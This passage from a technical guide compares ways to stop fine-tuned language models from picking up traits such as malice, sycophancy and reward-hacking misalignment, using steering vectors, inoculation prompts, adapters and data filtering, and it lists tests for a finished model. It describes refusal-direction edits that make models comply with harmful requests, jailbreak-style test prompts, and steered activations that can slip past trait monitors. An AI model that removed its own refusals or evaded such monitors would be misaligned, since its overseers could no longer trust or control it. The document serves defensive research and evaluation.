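where h(q, t) is the activation for question q under prompt t. Suppose μ = (3, 4), and two candidate prompts give activations of (4, 3) and (4, −3) on some question. Their cosines with μ are 0.96 and 0, so the developer should test the prompt that gives (4, 3) first, even if its wording looks harmless.

They measured how well this ranked the prompts by the amount of misalignment each one brought back, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a useless one:

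| Behaviour and model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

These are correlations in one family of models, and they don't prove that the similar activations cause the trait to return. But a good ranking is enough for choosing test prompts. We don't know whether the ranking would be as good after preventative steering. The context in steered training includes the vector as well as the prompt, so a developer would probably want to compute μ with the vector present. Prompts that push activations along the trait direction would then rank high, which seems sensible.

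In a few experiments, researchers tried to bring the trait back in steered models. One group fine-tuned Gemma 2B Instruct to confirm correct answers to greatest-common-divisor problems, then tested it with the inoculation prompt. The steered model was less sycophantic under this prompt than the model trained with it. The same researchers found a similar advantage for steering after fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on trivia questions with deliberately wrong answers. But when they fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on examples of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), the two methods left about the same amount of misalignment under the inoculation prompt.

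This comparison favours steering, because the steered models never saw the inoculation prompt during training. Their closest equivalent is the vector, so the researchers also added it back at evaluation. In the reward-hacking experiment, it brought out less misalignment than the prompt did. However, the vector had little effect even on models trained without a defence, so it was a weak trigger. On just eight questions, the undefended models gave misaligned answers only 2.6% of the time after training on the trivia data and 1.4% after the reward-hacking data. With so little misalignment to prevent, these two experiments provide little evidence about which method leaves fewer conditional traits. The sycophancy result is more informative, although it comes from one small model.

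A model that acts maliciously when a prompt tells it to may just be following instructions, so the developer should give the same prompts to the original model. If the original also complies, the trait did not necessarily come from fine-tuning. This comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning can change how readily a model follows or refuses instructions. A trait that appears in response to neutral prompts is more worrying, because nothing in them asks for it.

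### Lost learning and collapse

Preventative steering can also block the things that a developer wants the model to learn, as it did with the capital letters. The amount it blocks depends on the trait. Grant and colleagues repeated that test with other traits, again rewriting the training answers in capitals:

| Trait in the data | Coefficient | Trait score, without and with the vector | Capitals, without and with the vector |
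|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2 | 98.0 and 38.9 | 99% and 36% |
| Pirate speech | 1.5 | 81.4 and 0.0 | 86% and 2% |
| Hallucination | 9 | 99.8 and 96.0 | 99% and 65% |

The hallucination vector had the worst trade-off here, reducing a harmless habit by a third while preventing almost no hallucination. The pirate vector blocked the trait completely, but the model also learned almost none of the capitals.

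The usual checks don't detect this kind of loss. When Grant and colleagues trained a model on malicious answers written in capitals, raising the vector's coefficient from 0 to 6 increased coherence from 80.3 to 90.5 and reduced the share of capitals from 98.5% to 4.1%. Coherence probably rose because the model learned less from the data and so stayed closer to the original, which was already coherent. A model that learned nothing would keep its original coherence and MMLU scores, so the developer also has to test the skill that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

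Coherence scores do detect an intervention so strong that it destroys the model. Coefficients of 100 and above did this, as did forcing the sign of the gradient for too long. At weaker settings, answers may remain readable but get somewhat worse, and judge models differ on where this begins. In the malice experiments, GPT-4.1-mini scored 3.8% of answers below 50 for coherence, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 9.1% of them below 50. Coherence scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same judge.

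### Whether later fine-tuning undoes the effect

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a model again after it is finished. Poppi and Lukas (2026) point out in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* that even harmless data can partly undo behaviours the model acquired earlier, including safe ones. In an extreme case, the models trained against probes lost their safety after fine-tuning on 400 ordinary conversations. There is no comparable test for preventative steering, and the nearest evidence comes from a different kind of steering.

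Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, wrote a projection permanently into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For a unit vector v, they changed each matrix W that writes to the residual stream to

W′ = W − vvᵀW

This edit has the same effect as projecting v out of everything the layers write, but it needs no hook at inference. In some models they removed only part of the component along v. Because v was the direction for refusal, the edit made the models comply with harmful requests. They then trained all the weights further, using either supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data, which they estimate contained about 0.1% refusals, or reinforcement learning with a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores.

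These are the shares of 100 harmful requests that the models refused:

| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

Glass and colleagues express the surviving part of the effect as

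preservation = (original − after training) / (original − after the edit)

For Llama-3.2-3B after supervised fine-tuning, this is (97 − 63) / (97 − 8), or 0.38. The average over the five models was 0.31 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.98 after reinforcement learning. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the gap doesn't show that reinforcement learning is gentler in general.

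Glass and colleagues also made the models' answers shorter by amplifying a direction for brevity. The average length fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. It was 68.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 59.4 after reinforcement learning. They attribute the difference between refusal and brevity to the training data, which contain some refusals but nothing comparable that calls for long answers. An earlier version of the study, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, reached the same conclusion. This explanation fits the averages, but it doesn't account for the differences between models trained on the same data. After supervised fine-tuning, all three Llama models kept their brevity, but Qwen3-14B lost most of it and SOLAR-10.7B lost all of it.

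On average, training restored only 0.4% of what the edit had removed from the weights, even where most of the refusals came back. The models must have recovered the refusals in some other way, so a developer who finds the edit intact in the weights can't assume that it still suppresses refusals.

The 0.4% figure doesn't carry over to preventative steering, because preventative steering leaves no edit of known form to look for, only what the adapters learned. A constant vector also can't be folded into these matrices as a projection can, because it has to stay the same whatever the layer's input is. Refusal may also be easier to restore than a trait that a model never fully learned, because the original models already had that behaviour.

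The finding about behaviour probably does carry over. Later training can teach a suppressed behaviour again, and a small share of examples may be enough. The one-weight model from earlier gives the same result. Steering with ε = 2 left the trait at w = 1. If the developer trains again without the vector, on data that show the trait at level 3, w rises to 3 and the protection is lost. If the new data show it only at the original model's level of 2, w still rises to 2, so even harmless data would undo any reduction below the starting level.

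Grant and colleagues measured a stronger push towards malice once the vector was gone, which suggests that a steered model could relearn the trait quickly from similar data. They did not continue training, so how quickly the trait would return is unknown.

### Tests for a finished model

These tests are most informative when the finished model is compared with both the original model and one fine-tuned on the same data without the defence. The first comparison shows whether the model has become worse overall, and the second shows what the defence changed. If the budget allows, repeating the training with different random seeds also helps, since a difference of a few points between single runs may be chance.

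The order puts first the tests that could make the later ones meaningless or unnecessary.

1. Remove the vector or projection, read a sample of answers, and score their coherence. This reveals a collapsed model, and also the broken text that probe penalties can cause.

2. Score the trait on questions outside the training data, under the same system prompt as in training. A high score means that prevention failed. Count the high-scoring answers as well as taking the average, because a low average can hide a model that is occasionally very malicious.

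3. Test the skill or knowledge that the fine-tuning was for. A score well below the undefended model's reveals that the defence blocked wanted learning.

4. Run MMLU or another test of general ability, which reveals wider damage. A good result here doesn't make up for a bad one in the previous test.

5. Give the model harmful requests from at least two benchmarks, together with harmless requests that sound harmful. The harmful ones reveal lost refusals, and the harmless ones reveal excessive caution.

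6. Repeat the harmful requests with common attacks, such as an added string or an answer that someone has already started. This reveals safety that holds only against direct requests.

7. Repeat the trait test under other system prompts to reveal conditional traits. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) provides a short list to start from: an empty prompt, one asking for a safe and honest assistant, one asking for a malicious assistant, two that lift all rules or restrictions, two that ask for truthfulness, and "You tell it like it is". Add the prompt planned for deployment, paraphrases of any inoculation prompt, and the prompts whose activations are most similar to those in training.

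8. For a steered model, add the vector back and score the trait again, doing the same with the original model. If the finished model shows much more of the trait than the original does, training has probably taught it to express the trait when the vector is present, and other inputs that push activations the same way might bring it out.

9. Fine-tune a copy on a few hundred ordinary conversations of the kind a customer might use, then repeat the tests of the trait, the refusals and the system prompts. This reveals protection that later training would undo. If the developer does train the model further before release, the new version needs the whole list again.

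## Choosing between these methods and their alternatives

Most experiments so far compare one method with ordinary fine-tuning or with one other method, and each uses its own data. Riché and colleagues made the broadest comparison on the same data, and they included methods that need no trait direction.

### Nine training sets, each with a trait to keep and a trait to avoid

| Model | Trait to keep | Trait to avoid |
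|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | stating confidence levels | poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | academic references | misalignment from bad medical advice |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | technical terms | misalignment from risky financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | French | capital letters |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | French | misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | advertising | misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
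| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | French | writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | capital letters | hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B, no instruction training | capital letters | sycophancy |

Riché and colleagues tested five methods on each set: preventative steering, concept ablation fine-tuning, inoculation prompting, KL regularisation and a new method, inoculation adapters, in three versions. Like the probe experiments, KL regularisation adds a KL term on neutral text to the loss, but it uses no probe.

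To average over such different traits, they rescale both scores so that 0 is the original model's level. For the trait to keep, 1 is the level after training on clean data, and for the trait to avoid, 1 is the level after training with no defence. For example, if French rises from 0 to 0.9 with clean data and to 0.72 with some method, the method's rescaled score for French is 0.8. If misalignment rises from 0.02 to 0.42 with no defence and to 0.12 with the method, its rescaled score for misalignment is 0.25.

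On average, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than prompting or preventative steering did. A second version of the adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more. A third kept about as much of the wanted trait as training with no defence, and suppressed the unwanted one about as much as preventative steering did. Among the older methods, prompting and preventative steering had the best trade-offs. Concept ablation fine-tuning did worse, and KL regularisation did worst, even though Riché and colleagues picked its best setting separately for each set.

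The confidence intervals around these averages are wide, so the methods' ranking could change with other training sets. The comparison is also uneven on the four misalignment sets, because the results for prompting and preventative steering are each the best from three candidate prompts, whereas the adapters were the first ones that Riché and colleagues trained. However, they tried only two steering coefficients, 1 and 5, and used 5 throughout. The best coefficient varies a lot between models and traits, so preventative steering might do better with more tuning.

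### Supplying the trait with an adapter

An inoculation adapter replaces the steering vector with a small set of added weights. The developer trains a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait, then freezes it, attaches it to the model, and trains a second adapter on the real data. At deployment, the developer discards the first adapter and keeps the second. The method closely resembles the "security vectors" of Zhou and colleagues, which were also weights that supplied harmful behaviour only during fine-tuning.

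A steering vector adds the same εv to every activation, but an adapter's output, BAx, depends on the input x. It can therefore supply more of the trait at some tokens than at others. The second version, the gated adapter, can also learn where to hold back. It computes

B(g(x) ⊙ Ax), where g(x) = σ(Wx + b)

Here ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and g(x) contains one number between 0 and 1 for each rank of the adapter. Every gate starts at 0.5, and only W and b change during training. The third version also multiplies the corresponding part of the new adapter by 1 − g(x). Where a gate is 0.9, the frozen adapter works at 90% strength and the new one at 10%, so the new adapter learns little from those tokens.

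The protection depends on what the frozen adapter contains. Random weights of the same overall size gave about the same results as no defence, and an adapter trained on an unrelated trait protected much less than one trained on the relevant trait. Adapters trained on text that didn't resemble the task data worked about as well as those trained on rewritten task data, so a developer could reuse one adapter across several projects.

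Adapters seem most useful when no prompt can bring out the trait, as in the last three sets of the table. In the cipher set, the letter at position i of a word, counting from 0, moves forward by (7 + i) mod 21 places in the alphabet, so "oui" becomes "vcr". The model couldn't follow this rule when a prompt described it, so the prompt didn't bring out the cipher during training and didn't stop the model from learning it. With each of the three adapters, the model learned to answer in ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training data contained no unencoded French.

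These three sets also made it hard to extract a steering vector. The usual filter on trait scores rejected every pair of answers, so Riché and colleagues kept the pairs with the largest difference in score, even when both answers were on the same side of the threshold. The resulting vectors failed only on sycophancy, which the adapters partly suppressed.

### Steering or a prompt

Another group compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting in several supervised experiments and concluded that steering did as well or better. Their clearest results come from fine-tuning Mistral-Small-24B on mathematics answers written in equal parts Spanish, French and German. Adding a Spanish vector during training suppressed Spanish more than the best of six ways of prompting did. Adding the Spanish and French vectors together suppressed both languages almost completely and left German, while prompts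 that named two languages had a much weaker effect.

Developers can also use vectors to strengthen a trait, by subtracting them during training. Subtracting the Spanish vector made the finished model use much more Spanish, as the one-weight model predicts. Prompts such as "never speak Spanish", which were meant to do the same, reduced Spanish instead. Combining vectors adjusted the balance between languages. Adding the Spanish vector alone left more French than German, but also subtracting a tenth of the German vector left the two almost equal.

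Subtraction also increased sycophancy in a small model trained on mathematics. It increased misalignment in a model trained on reward hacking, but not in one trained on wrong trivia answers.

The evidence on misalignment is much weaker than the evidence on languages. Both methods reduced misalignment to zero, but the higher of the two undefended rates was only 2.6%. A critic objected that eight questions can't support claims about effects this small, however many answers the model gives to each. A single question that drew misaligned answers 21% of the time would produce that 2.6% average even if the other seven never drew any. The critic added that in the original research on emergent misalignment, the rate was about two thirds lower on a larger set of questions chosen in advance. This is a strong objection to the misalignment results, but it doesn't affect the large shifts between languages.

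Grant and colleagues found cases where prompting clearly wins:

| Model and trait | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mild malice | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, extreme malice | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, extreme malice | 90.9 | 55.8 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, hallucination | 99.2 | 98.5 | 56.3 |

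For Llama, the two methods were only roughly matched in strength, but even steering with a coefficient of 9 left far more malice than prompting did.

Steering still works better than prompting when the model already has the trait. Single prompts reduced malice in the moderately malicious model by only 8.7 points on average, while steering removed almost all of it.

Prompts are also easier to use because they need no vector or access to activations. They therefore work through a commercial fine-tuning service, as they did for GPT-4.1. With prompts, interpretability also remains a more independent check, because the developer hasn't used the model's internals in training. Preventative steering doesn't reward the model for a low probe score, but it moves the activations away from the trait, so a monitor that uses the same direction with its old threshold might miss malicious answers.

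The main difficulty with prompts is choosing one. Anthropic warns on its Alignment Science blog that how strongly a prompt brings out a behaviour is a noisy predictor of how well it protects against that behaviour, so developers may not be able to pick a good prompt in advance. It also says that training for more epochs sometimes weakens the protection. Consistent with this, Grant and colleagues found that malice rose gradually during training with prompts but levelled off early with steering. A prompt can also leave the trait dependent on context. Kwon and colleagues conclude that prompting makes a trait rarer by default but still accessible.

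A few clean examples can reduce this problem. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don’t Inoculate Everything* describes training sets in which 95% of examples show both traits and 5% are clean, showing only the wanted one. The modified method treats the clean examples separately and repeats them until they make up a quarter of the training positions. On average over five combinations of model and traits, this reduced leakage of the unwanted trait to the level of models trained only on clean data. It also preserved more of the wanted trait than prompting on every example did.

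### Using the direction to remove examples

A developer can also use a trait direction to find the examples that teach the trait, remove them, and fine-tune normally on the rest. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compared several ways to rank the examples. The simplest, which they call a vector filter, averages the activations over an answer and takes the dot product with v. A slower one, projection difference, comes from Chen and colleagues' work on persona vectors:

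score = v · (activation for the training answer − activation for the model's own answer)

It needs the original model to answer every training question, but it measures what the example would change. Take v = (0.6, 0.8) and two examples:

| Example | Training answer | Model's own answer | Vector filter | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 0.5) | 2.6 | 0.4 |

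The vector filter would remove B first, although the model already answers that question in nearly the same way. Projection difference would remove A first, which differs more from the model's current answer.

The third method, concept influence, uses gradients to estimate how training on an example would change the activation along v. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference took 142 seconds, and concept influence took 1,170 seconds plus some compute-heavy preparation.

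Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by removing examples and retraining. On four datasets that were half harmful and half benign, removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced malice and sycophancy. Concept influence was the most reliable method. The vector filter worked well when the harmful examples resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when they didn't, for example when training on mathematical mistakes made the model malicious. This is probably because a wrong sum doesn't lie along the "evil" direction the way a reckless opinion does.

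They also tested the vector filter on the OpenAssistant conversations, which are real exchanges, about 2 to 3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but malice only to 0.8. This is attractive because the model learned as much from far less data. However, the difference in malice is only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and some of it may come from training on less data, since malice rose with the amount of data.

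Filtering out whole examples suits data in which the trait and the skill appear in different examples. It can't help with data like the capitalised Spanish, where every answer has both. Filtering individual tokens can sometimes help, but in Bhalla and colleagues' experiments it worked less well for diffuse traits such as overconfidence than for traits tied to particular words.

### Larger models and realistic data

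Most of the evidence comes from open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, trained with LoRA on supervised examples. The largest model in Tang and colleagues' audit of refusals, for instance, has 14 billion. Riché and colleagues went up to a compressed model with 70 billion, but a handful of runs is too few to show whether the methods work better or worse on larger models.

Bhalla and colleagues give the best idea of how the methods might fare in ordinary post-training. They used DPO on Dolci, a public collection of preference pairs that teaches many skills at once and wasn't built to contain a particular bad trait. The training still made the models comply with harmful requests more often. They tried to prevent this in four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Reward shaping, which subtracts a concept's score from the reward, was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals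 of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. They dropped inoculation prompting from this test because it gave no consistent improvement.

Bhalla and colleagues first steered the model while it processed the preferred answers, to make it refuse more than the training data alone would. This made the refusal vector less effective in the trained model, which suggests that the weights had adapted to counteract it. Steering helped when they instead added the refusal vector while the model processed the rejected answers. Some of those answers were refusals, and because the vector accounted for the refusal, training did less to discourage refusing.

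Narrow behaviours were harder to prevent. Training on Dolci also made Llama-3.1-8B flatter users who asked about physics, write questionable fan fiction, recognise benchmark questions and invent links to support services. The best method for each behaviour reduced it on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the other behaviours are mixed up with broader ones in the data. Experiments that plant a trait in every example may therefore make prevention look easier than it is.

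The main published result for production training concerns inoculation prompting. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), cited by Riché and colleagues, found that it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90% in production reinforcement learning. The model still learned to reward hack, but this generalised much less to worse behaviour.

In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised training, the model generates its own training answers, so a prompt that asks for bad behaviour can make the model explore more of it. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) avoided this by generating answers under a prompt that discourages the behaviour and then training on them under one that encourages it. Preventative steering could presumably do the same by adding the vector only for the training step, but the experiments above don't test this.

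### A worked case

Suppose a company has 5,000 answers from its support staff, all accurate about its products but flattering to the customer. It wants an 8-billion-parameter open model to learn the facts without the flattery, and it has the budget for ten training runs. At about 15 minutes each, the runs would take two and a half hours on one GPU, and writing good test questions will probably take longer.

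The first run should be done without a defence. It might raise sycophancy from 20 to 80, measured on at least 50 different questions, and accuracy on the product facts from 5% to 90%. If sycophancy had stayed near 20, the company could have stopped there.

Next, the company could rank the examples by projection difference, which would take about 12 minutes at the speed Kowal and colleagues report. If a fifth of the answers contained most of the flattery, removing them would be the simplest solution. Here every answer contains flattery, so the company has to intervene in training.

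A fixed inoculation prompt is the best method to try first. It takes little effort and doesn't directly modify the model's internal representations, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct single prompts protected against sycophancy much better on average than steering with a coefficient of 2. The company should check that the prompt makes the original model flatter people, and try two wordings because it can't be sure in advance which will protect better. It should also compute the loss on the answers only, because Grant and colleagues found that including the questions made prompts block more of the model's learning of other things in the data.

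What to do next depends on the result:

| Result with the prompt | Next step |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy near 20, accuracy near 90% | Keep this model and run the remaining tests |
| Sycophancy near 20, accuracy far below 90% | Write some candid answers and leave the prompt off them, or steer with a coefficient of 1 |
| Sycophancy still high | Steer with coefficients of 1, 2 and 3, after checking the gradient cosine at each |
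| Sycophancy low at first but back under ordinary system prompts | Try steering or a plain inoculation adapter |

Training once without a defense, once with each of two prompts, and once with each of three steering coefficients takes six runs. If none of the prompts or coefficients works, an inoculation adapter takes two more runs, one to train the adapter and one to train on the task. The adapter also needs its own training set of flattering answers. The last two runs should repeat the best method with new random seeds, since a single good result may be luck.

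Steering would be the first choice if the model in this case already flattered people, perhaps because another team had fine-tuned it earlier. The same is true if the company wanted to set a trait, such as warmth, at a particular level, because it can adjust a coefficient more finely than the wording of a prompt.
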